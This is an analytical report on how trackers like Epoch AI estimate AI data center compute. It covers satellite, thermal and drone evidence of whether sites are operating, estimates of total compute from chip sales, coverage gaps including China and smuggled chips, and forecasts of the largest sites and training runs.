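- Moving fans. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the image and a stationary one doesn't.
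- Water vapour. Vapour from cooling towers can condense into a visible cloud above them when the air is cold.
- Parked cars. They suggest that staff are present, though construction workers also park cars.

The images from March 5, 2026 show how an analyst can use these signs together. Building 1, which Epoch AI already counted as operating, had vapour above some of its cooling towers. Building 4 had none, and a crane still stood over it. Warm or dry air can also explain missing vapour, but both buildings were in the same weather, so its absence at Building 4 was better evidence than it would have been without the comparison. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity.

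The table gives the range of dates in which each building began operating, based on Epoch AI's record. The last two columns show how much each building added to the campus total.

| Building | Last entry before it counted as operating | First entry with signs of operation | Days between | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 24, 2025 | June 11, 2025 | 107 | 42 | 19,000 |
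| 4 | March 5, 2026 | May 12, 2026 | 68 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | May 12, 2026 | August 18, 2026 | 98 | 83 | 40,000 |
| Total | | | | 170 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI uses the first date with signs of operation as the start date, which makes each building appear to open slightly late. If the true start was equally likely on any day between that date and the previous image, the recorded dates are late by an average of 34 to 54 days. More frequent images would reduce that error.

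Epoch AI observed that the buildings looked complete and that some of their fans were turning. It is fairly safe to infer that the buildings were in use, although engineers also run fans when they test a cooling system. The capacity figures depend on further assumptions. Epoch AI counts a building's full IT power once it considers the building operational, but seeing fans spin on some towers doesn't show how much of that power the servers draw. The 170 MW figure comes from the cooling model, and the 81,000 H100e figure also depends on assumptions about which Huawei chips are inside and that about 76% of the racks are full.

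Independent evidence supports part of the power estimate. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of four buildings, one of them not yet running, at 286 MW and compared this with a 304 MW substation (6% larger) and 230 MW of backup generators (20% smaller). Epoch AI's IT power figure for the same buildings is 216 MW, so the 286 MW probably refers to facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.32. The comparison supports the estimated size of the campus but not the opening dates.

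The fourth building in that estimate is Building 2, which had not yet started operating when Epoch AI published its record in November 2026. Around September 23, 2026, the building passed a "completion acceptance filing", a registration that normally follows the inspection of a finished building. The local government called it "a critical step toward the project's entry into operation". Epoch AI treated the filing date as the date of structural completion and added three months for installing the servers, which gives an expected start of December 22, 2026.

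An earlier image would have given a different date. Epoch AI's entry for June 7 describes Building 2 as structurally complete, with some construction equipment still around it, and three months from then would have been early September. Epoch AI preferred the filing because little construction remained by August 18. That is reasonable, but it shifts the estimated date for 46 MW and 23,000 H100e, 28% of the campus's computing capacity in August, by three and a half months. A new image showing whether fans were moving would help settle the date.

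The expected start of Building 6, in February 2028, is much less certain. Epoch AI averaged two estimates of construction time. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building on Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. These differ by about 180 days, so if either is exactly right, the average is wrong by about three months.

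An unconfirmed report says the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings. In August 2026, Building 6 was the only new one under construction, and Huawei had not started work on Building 3.

### Thermal imagery

Thermal satellite images record emitted heat instead of reflected sunlight. Heat is a more direct sign of operation than a finished roof, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. The London company SatVu sells thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel.

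SatVu's main example for data centers is an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that the image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu says the pattern reveals which parts of the site are running. The company also claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that heat can reveal the start of operation days or weeks before a public announcement, and that its monitoring is continuous and works in any weather.

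The Rockdale image supports only part of this. It shows that a satellite can distinguish where a working site emits heat. SatVu would need images from before and after the mine opened to show that it could detect when a site starts operating, and meter readings to show how closely heat follows electricity use. It published no meter readings with the image.

The image was also at least two years old when SatVu used it in January 2026 to advertise detection "in near real-time". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, whose camera had failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*.

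SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* lists it as operational. ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* (2026) describes images from the satellite that SatVu published in May. These images show energy facilities and don't test the claims about data centers.

One satellite can't watch a site continuously, and clouds block heat radiation as well as visible light. SatVu's plan for up to 20 passes a day depends on a constellation of ten satellites, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026). HotSat-2 crosses the equator at about noon and about midnight local time. The midnight images should be easier to interpret, because at noon the sun heats every roof, whether or not the servers below are running.

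The resolution limits the method to fairly large objects. A 3.5 metre pixel is about two-thirds as wide as a 5.5 metre cooling tower fan at Google's Omaha site, and much wider than a chiller fan. An analyst could probably tell whether a row of cooling units was warm but could not count the fans in use. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, told Payload that customers often combine the company's data with optical and radar images.

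Drones can take thermal cameras much closer to a site. On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a drone over a data center that the cloud company Nebius is building in Vineland, New Jersey. Industry reports had given start dates of October 2025 for the first building and February 2026 for the second, each 50 MW, but neither was running. SynMax found that the first had cooling units installed across its roof, all of them cold, and that workers were still putting up the second building's steel frame.

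An ordinary photograph would have revealed the error at the second building but probably not at the first, which looked complete from outside. The drone's result is convincing for the day of the flight, since 50 MW of servers would have produced a lot of heat. A similar result would be less conclusive for a building with only a few racks switched on.

SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that the company's survey of Abilene found heat across all the cooling equipment of the first two buildings. The survey confirmed that the buildings were running but not when they had started. Crusoe said the facility became operational on September 30, 2025, while the research firm Industrial Information Resources gave July 31. Both could be right if the first racks were in use before Crusoe considered the buildings finished. SynMax would have had to fly over the site several times that summer to date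 the start by heat.

SynMax sells drone surveys, so its tests, like SatVu's, are not independent. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell thermal images, also uses ones taken by drones to judge whether a site is running. Its methodology gives an error range for the cooling model but not for that judgement. An independent test would compare thermal images of many sites, including some that were complete but idle, with the sites' metered electricity use.

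### The gas turbines in Memphis

Images can also show whether a company has installed more equipment than its permits allow. Gas turbines are fairly easy to count from above. According to FAS, they have round exhaust stacks with square air filters beside them, and they stand in rows facing the same way.

On March 31, 2025, a photographer on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, took pictures of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. FAS counts 35 turbines at the site in aerial images from that spring, and reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

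The count of 35 turbines is much better supported than the conclusion that they violated xAI's permits. FAS calls the violation clear but doesn't report how the company or the county health department explained the turbines. A photograph can't show whether the law required a permit for each temporary turbine, and an ordinary photograph is poor evidence of how many were running. If some were exempt or in storage, 20 would overstate the number operating unlawfully.

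FAS also concludes from the October image that xAI was keeping to its allowance. Twelve turbines are within a limit of 15, but air permits normally restrict emissions as well as the number of machines. An inspector would need fuel records or measurements at the exhaust stacks to check the emissions limits.

FAS points out that a satellite image could have revealed the extra turbines too. A new highest-resolution image would have cost about $750 at SkyFi's prices. It is harder for an outsider to find the permits to compare with the turbine count. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* quotes Epoch AI as noting that xAI placed turbines for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Someone who searched only Tennessee's records would have found no permits for those turbines.

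## Estimating how much compute the trackers miss

A tracker's list contains only the sites that somebody has found, however well it measures and dates them. Coverage is the share of all deployed AI compute that the listed sites account for:

- Coverage = H100e at the listed sites in operation ÷ H100e of all AI chips in use worldwide

To estimate the share of compute it covers, a tracker divides the sum of its estimates for individual sites by total compute. It can't get the total by adding up sites without a complete list, so Epoch AI estimates the total from manufacturers' chip sales.

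### From 15% to 46% in thirteen months

Epoch AI opened its database to the public on November 4, 2025, with 13 sites, all in the United States. Together they had about 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that chips delivered to customers worldwide totaled roughly 15 million H100e, so the database covered about 16.7% of them. Epoch AI gave the share as "~15%", but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

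By March 31, 2026, the listed sites had 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e, or 26%, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. An outsider can roughly reproduce the 5.2 million from Epoch AI's published table of each site's capacity by date. Adding each site's latest figure up to March 31 gives 4.9 million, about 5% less. The sum must exclude an entry labelled "TEST for cooling quantities", which duplicates Google's Omaha site.

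Coverage reached an estimated 44% across 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, Epoch AI put it at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

The world's stock of chips was growing fast over the same months, so a list that nobody updated would have covered a shrinking share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Coverage rose because the listed sites expanded and Epoch AI added new ones. Some of the added sites had already been running for months, so the growth in listed compute overstates the growth in the world's compute.

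### Counting chips from sales

Epoch AI starts with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia, the largest manufacturer, reports for AI computing products. It splits that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. Revenue from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, comes to about $126 billion, or 4.2 million chips at roughly $30,000 each.

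Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures that allow a check. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The total number of chips is only 2% too low, but a Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100, so the error in computing power is larger:

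- Huang's figures: 4 + (3 × 2.5) = 11.5 million H100e
- Epoch AI's model: 4.3 + (2.54 × 2.5) = 10.65 million H100e, or 7% less

If the world total is 7% too low, coverage looks 7% higher than it is (46% instead of 43%, for example).

Other manufacturers disclose less. Google doesn't publish sales of its TPU chips, so Epoch AI estimates them from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least certain, and uses Amazon's large data centers to set a minimum for them. Overestimating Amazon's sites could therefore raise both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage fraction, which would partly hide the error.

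Epoch AI leaves out smaller chip makers, which makes coverage look too high, but it also doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes coverage look too low. It considers both effects small because the companies it tracks account for a large majority of AI compute and most chips are recent.

Installation delays could matter more, because the sales data include chips that customers have received but not yet switched on. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five makers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That puts the total at about 4.5 million H100e, nearly a third of the 15 million that customers had received by late 2025. If those chips were still in storage, counting them as deployed would make it look as if trackers had missed sites that didn't exist yet.

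Epoch AI seems to have allowed for this in its March 2026 figure. Adding the fourth quarter's 4.5 million to the earlier 15 million gives 19.5 million, close to the 20.2 million it used, so that figure probably leaves out chips delivered from January to March. This is likely but not certain, because the 15 million is a round number.

### Where the range of 30 to 79% comes from

Much of the uncertainty is in the world total. Epoch AI says that most of the 90% intervals in its sales data extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. If the total were off by that much and the site estimates were exact, coverage would be between 46 ÷ 1.5 = 31% and 46 × 1.5 = 69%. The lower figure is close to the bottom of the published interval, but the upper figure is not close to the top.

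Errors in the site estimates (a factor of 1.4 or less at four sites in five) widen the range further. Unrelated errors would largely cancel out over 99 sites, but errors with a common cause, such as a wrong assumption about how much power Google's servers need per chip, would not. In the worst case, with every site estimate off in the same direction and by the same proportion, the 90% range for the listed compute would be a factor of about 1.54 either way. Combining that with the factor of 1.5 for the world total, as two independent errors, gives a coverage of 25 to 83%. The published interval lies between these two calculations, as expected if the errors at different sites are partly related.

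The rise from 44% in September to 46% in December is much smaller than the interval, but it could still be real, since most of the errors would have affected both figures equally. "About half" is a loose description of what is missing, because the interval for the unlisted share runs from 21% to 70%.

### The unlisted half

By two estimates, the list misses 20 to 25 million H100e, or 14 to 17 times the compute of Colossus 2. The first is based on the five largest sites on the list, which average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power. If all 15.7 GW on the list had that ratio, the listed sites would have 17 million H100e, and dividing by the list's 46% share gives a world total of about 37 million. The second is based on sales data. If quarterly deliveries kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e in late 2025, manufacturers would have delivered another 22 million by the end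 of September 2026, for a total of 42 million.

Much of the missing compute is at sites that don't meet the criteria for the list, so the gap doesn't mean that companies have hidden 14 sites of that size. Epoch AI includes a site if it will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A 50 MW site at 1,100 H100e per megawatt would have 55,000 H100e, so about 360 such sites would account for 20 million. There are many data centers of modest size. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF counted 831 data center construction sites worldwide at the end of September 2025, with a total of over 23 GW. That is an average of about 28 MW per site, though many of these buildings won't hold AI chips.

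Epoch AI also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Judging by Nvidia's revenue, the chips sold by then are a small part of today's stock. Between February 2023 and January 2024, the company earned $38.9 billion from AI computing products, which would equal sales of 1.27 million H100s at about $30,700 each. The previous year's $11.3 billion would equal sales of about 940,000 of the older A100s at $12,000 each, or 0.3 million H100e. Those two years therefore added at most about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the March 2026 world total and about 4% of December's.

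However, a building's age is a poor guide to the age of its chips. A company can put new chips into a data center that opened in 2020, and Epoch AI's date rule would normally exclude the site. The rule could therefore leave out much more compute than the 1.6 million H100e suggests.

Sites outside the United States are a third source of missing compute. In March 2026, Epoch AI's table included only three, in Malaysia, China and Indonesia, with about 450,000 of its 4.9 million H100e (9%). The rest of the gap is probably chips that took longer than a quarter to install, for example because a building was waiting for power. These groups overlap (a 40 MW site in Japan that opened in 2022 would fall under two of the exclusions), so adding up separate estimates would count some chips twice.

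### Earlier and rival lists

A list's coverage depends more on the size of its sites than on their number. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and estimated that these systems accounted for 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI got similar coverage from 13 sites eight months after that data ended.

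Pilz and colleagues' database includes any system that, when it started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus with 200,000 chips, so a system of about 2,000 H100s qualified. Such a system would need around 2.4 MW, far below Epoch AI's current 100 MW threshold for listing a site. The older database is therefore better for studying small systems that their owners announced.

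It relied mainly on company announcements, the Top500 list and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, so its coverage was poor for companies that disclose little. Pilz and colleagues noted that Google hardly publicises where it deploys its TPUs. Satellite images and permits have since filled much of that gap, and 16 of the 56 sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 table are named after Google.

Pilz and colleagues also calculated that the systems they listed had about 10% of the performance of all AI chips ever produced and about 15% of the chips held by the largest companies. Their list included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's records. A list can therefore be fairly good for studying frontier training and still miss most of the world's chips.

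Trackers also disagree about the largest sites, which are the easiest to find. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a video in which SemiAnalysis ranked the ten largest AI data centers. The ranking put Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, in the first two places and Amazon's New Carlisle site fourth, whereas Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW.

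Part of the disagreement is over what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis treats several campuses as a single "AI supercomputer" if fast network links let a company train one model across them, while Epoch AI lists Google's Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs sites separately. The definition doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because on Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, those three sites together had 237,000 H100e (65,000 + 80,000 + 92,000), about half of New Carlisle's 470,000.

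SemiAnalysis also counted power that Google uses for ordinary cloud services. It estimated that the Columbus cluster exceeded 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW was for AI. The larger figure is useful for grid planning but would overstate Google's AI capacity in a comparison of AI companies.

Outsiders can't settle the remaining differences, because SemiAnalysis sells its data. The video covered ten sites, while the paid model tracks 5,000 facilities using property records, permits, public records requests and software that analyses satellite images. Pilz and colleagues couldn't use it for their study because it isn't open to public analysis, and they noted that such databases focus more on current systems than on past trends. BloombergNEF published a worldwide total, which shows the size of the industry but can't be used to check any one site. SemiAnalysis's customers may well already see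 many of the sites missing from Epoch AI's list, but we can't conclude this from the 5,000 figure, because most of those facilities are probably not AI data centers.

### Legal chip purchases in China

China is the hardest large country to cover because few permits or company statements are available to outsiders. Its stock of chips is easier to estimate than its sites, because a sale appears in the manufacturer's accounts wherever the buyer installs the chips. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's Chinese sales mainly from the revenue Nvidia reported for chips designed for China.

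The newsletter ChinaTalk used the same approach to count the foreign chips that China bought legally. The figures below are from its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies largely on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Chips bought | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
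| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 22,000 |
| Total | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 |

The order of the Nvidia chips follows American export controls. The United States restricted the A100 in October 2022. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips, until the United States restricted those too a year later. The H20, which has much less computing power, remained legal until April 2025. It makes up three-quarters of the chips in the table and about half of the computing power. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running trained models, so the H100e figure understates the H20's value for that purpose.

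ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The range is fairly narrow because the sellers are public companies. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide without a special version for China.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to customers outside China. Smuggling therefore doesn't change the world total, but it makes China's share look too small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 40% more than China's legal purchases of foreign chips.

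Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts from allegations in indictments and news reports that chips left the legitimate supply chain. These total about 282,000 H100e, nearly 90% of it from two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment (about 141,000 H100e). Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported (about 111,000 H100e).

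Epoch AI then discounts the allegations and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro equipment reached China, and that up to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. The middle of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, comes to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes the reports are 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. Its central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which implies a total of about 610,000 H100e. Its full simulation has a median of 530,000.

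The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI based its central guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed a range of 10 to 80%. In the simplified calculation above, those two rates give 1.5 million and 190,000 H100e, almost the same as the simulation's interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A footnote in Epoch's report gives the upper limit of the detection rate as 60%, which would raise the low figure to about 255,000.

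The second estimate starts from the sellers inside China. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 145,000 chips. Its full simulation, covering 2024 and 2025, has a median of 700,000 H100e.

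The combined interval is narrower than either of the two behind it, partly because of averaging. The two estimates aren't fully independent because they share some cases, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the Supermicro indictment are also among those that reporters saw on sale, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other published estimates don't provide much of an independent check. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI modelled its vendor estimate on that work, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 alone by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, when the Supermicro indictment became public.

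Trade statistics are a more independent source. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, so the gap is evidence of large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove the amount.

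C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Those purchases are well documented but are a tiny fraction of any of the estimates.

Knowing that a chip reached China doesn't help much in finding it. Vendors told reporters about orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one of 2,000. Even the largest would need only about 2.4 MW, which an ordinary building could supply without the outdoor equipment that reveals a large AI site.

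### Why uneven coverage distorts comparisons between countries

A country's share of the compute on a tracker's list equals its true share multiplied by the tracker's coverage of that country divided by its coverage of the world. If the tracker covers a country half as well as it covers the world as a whole, that country's share on the list will be half its true share.

In March 2026, the only Chinese site in Epoch AI's table was Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, with 130,000 H100e, or 2.6% of the listed total. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have bought 904,000 H100e of domestic chips, mostly Huawei's. Adding legal imports and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips gives about 1.82 million H100e in the country, or 9% of a world total of 20 million. This is close to the official Chinese total if officials count in 16-bit operations. By these estimates, the table covered about 7% of the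 compute in China and 26% elsewhere, and it understated China's share by a factor of about 3.5.

The gap remains even if China's stock is only 1.15 million H100e, the sum of the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges, which would put coverage at 11%. Epoch AI has since added Huawei's Horinger campus, but that campus has less compute than Zhangbei.

Comparing lists from different dates can be even more misleading. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset and China 15%, and thought this split was broadly representative. Comparing that 15% with the 2.6% a year later would suggest that China's share had collapsed. It may well have fallen somewhat, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But much of the apparent fall occurs because Epoch AI chose to start with the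 largest American sites.

Even a complete list of sites would not show how much compute each country's companies use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e in foreign data centers over the internet, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which would bring their total available compute to 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world total. A companion article reached about the same total by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models, though ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right within an order of magnitude.

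Much of this foreign compute is in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's June table listed a Malaysian campus, DayOne Nusajaya, with 280,000 H100e, more than twice as much as Zhangbei. The table did not name the campus's chip owner or user, and a map of sites would count all of its compute as Malaysian.

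## Using the data to forecast compute and electricity demand

A tracker can also use its list of sites to forecast compute and electricity demand, because a company that plans to open a very large data center in 2028 has usually started building it by late 2026. Researchers use these forecasts to estimate how much compute AI companies will have for training, and grid planners need them to decide which power lines to build.

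### How far ahead construction sites show

The sites in Epoch AI's database took 1 to 3.6 years to build, so much of the capacity that will open in the next two or three years is already visible as cleared land, foundations or steel. The database contains dates as late as 2030, but Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, considered it likely to cover the largest sites only from 2024 to 2028.

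A forecast based on known sites leaves out more future sites the further ahead it looks, because some companies build much faster than others. Epoch AI's first entry for Colossus 2 is from February 28, 2025, when the site had no computing capacity. By October 19, less than eight months later, it had 280,000 H100 equivalents. A company that matched this pace could start a site in late 2027 and open it by mid-2028, and no list from 2026 would include it.

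### How fast the largest site is growing

According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of about 2.3-fold a year. Its computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Compute per megawatt has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, a little below the 1.6-fold growth in chips' performance per watt. The two trends are reasonably consistent, with companies building larger sites and filling them with more efficient chips.

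The compute trend rests on very few sites. Cottier took the largest site at each date, which left ten past observations and five projections. The past records in Epoch AI's published table belong to five sites (Google's Papillion, the first Colossus, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus), and New Carlisle set three of the records. The power trend starts at about the same time and presumably rests on similarly few sites.

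To see how much errors in the data could matter, Cottier ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed each site's capacity and opening date. He assumed that four in five record-holding sites have a true capacity within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate and opened within three months of the estimated date. The resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. That range includes the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the compute of newly sold chips, so the data can't show whether compute is becoming more concentrated in the largest sites.

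A smooth trend also hides the jumps between records. In June 2026 Cottier expected no data center to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The table compares Epoch AI's next three projected records with the trend line, which starts at 93,000 H100e in August 2024 and grows 3.3-fold a year.

| Projected record | Date | Projected H100e | Trend line | Projection as a share of trend |
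|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 3.9 million | 51% |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 77% |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 5.3 million | 70% |

Cottier described the last two sites as a return to trend. They would still be 23 to 30% below the trend line, but an error of a few months in their opening dates could explain that. The trend is much less useful for the months in between. It gives about 2.9 million H100e for July 2027, twice Colossus 2's present capacity, and no known site is due to be that large by then.

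The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling Colossus 2's 1,246 MW every ten months would give about 4,200 MW by then, nearly twice as much. Growth may be slowing, or the largest site of 2028 may not exist yet. The data can't show which is true until more sites have started construction.

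### Checking the June projections in November

Epoch AI's June table included projections for the rest of 2026, which can be checked against its later estimates. The table below covers the five sites with the most compute in Epoch AI's list in late November.

| Site | Projection made in June | Projected date | Estimate in late November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 H100e | July 1 | 1,475,000 H100e | +34% |
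| Abilene | 1,000,000 | November 1 | 1,019,000 | +2% |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | June 21 | 818,000 | 0% |
| Prometheus | 1,000,000 | October 1 | 770,000 | −23% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | June 14 | 769,000 | +4% |
| Total | 4,660,000 | | 4,851,000 | +4% |

The total was close to the projection because a large overshoot at one site offset a large shortfall at another. Colossus 2 is above its projection because SpaceXAI added another phase. Epoch AI put the site at 946 MW on November 6, behind New Carlisle, and at 1,246 MW later that month. Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus barely changed after May, when it was 760,000 H100e.

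This test overstates the method's accuracy. Both columns are Epoch AI's own estimates, so an error in chips per megawatt would affect them equally. Choosing the five largest sites in November also favours those that grew as planned. The two figures for Abilene differ by only 2%, but Kern (2026) noted in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Oracle had not confirmed the opening of the last two buildings there, which Epoch AI dates to around November 1.

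### From a site to a training run

An outsider can estimate the largest training run that a site could support from its peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. For a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 at one-third utilisation, the calculation is:

- 1.475 million H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 2.92 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak
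- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds
- 2.92 × 10²¹ × 7.78 × 10⁶ × ⅓ = about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations

The next table changes one assumption at a time and then all of them together.

| Assumption changed | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Site capacity 1.3 times lower or higher | 5.8 × 10²⁷ to 9.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of one-quarter or one-half | 5.7 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Run of 60 or 180 days | 5.0 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
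| All three | 2.9 × 10²⁷ to 3.0 × 10²⁸ |

The combined range is tenfold, and the site's capacity contributes less to it than either the length of the training run or the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Better images of Colossus 2 would therefore improve the estimate only slightly. Cooling equipment doesn't reveal how long a run lasts. Heat shows at most that the chips are busy, and busy chips may still be achieving only a small share of their peak speed.

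Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year. At the fivefold rate, a frontier run in mid-2027 would need about 2.5 million H100e if it lasted as long as the run for Grok 4. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in 2027, which is about 1.8 million H100e at its current ratio of compute to power. Companies could make up the difference by training for about 40% longer, using several sites or letting growth in training compute slow down. A forecaster can't tell which they will choose from the size of the sites alone.

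### Why a site's capacity says little about one model

The 7.6 × 10²⁷ figure assumes that one company uses every chip at Colossus 2 for a single run. Epoch AI lists three users there: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor. If each had a third of the chips, the largest run would be about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, with the other assumptions unchanged. Nobody outside the companies knows the split, and it could change without any visible sign at the site. A user may also use much of its share for smaller experiments or for answering customers' requests.

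Training across several sites could raise the figure. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of Abilene and as one of two users, with Microsoft, of Fairwater Atlanta. Together these sites have 1.79 million H100e, 21% more than Colossus 2. A run using all of both sites would reach about 9.2 × 10²⁷ operations. Such a run is unlikely before late 2027 if Epoch AI is right about single-site training, but it is possible, so the capacity of the largest site is not a firm upper limit on the largest model.

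Not knowing who will use a site makes forecasts for individual companies even weaker, though it doesn't affect forecasts of total compute. Epoch AI's June table gave no owner or user for QTS Cedar Rapids, which it projected would become the largest site in November 2027. Cleanview's list connects a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids with Meta. If that is right and Meta uses the whole campus, Meta would have the two largest sites at the start of 2028, with a combined 7.2 million H100e. If the tenant is one of Meta's rivals, Meta would have about half as much.

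### How often projects open late

SynMax, a satellite monitoring company, analysed delays at American data centers for the Financial Times, which published the results on April 17, 2026. Nearly 40% of the projects due for completion in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to Delfineo's summary of the article, *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, SynMax looked for milestones such as land clearing and foundations in satellite images, then compared them with permits, company statements and interviews.

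The 1.4 GW Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed cleared land for six of its ten buildings and construction on only one. SynMax thought the first building could be ready in December at the earliest, but similar projects suggested late 2027. A second OpenAI site, in Milam County, also had only one building under construction.

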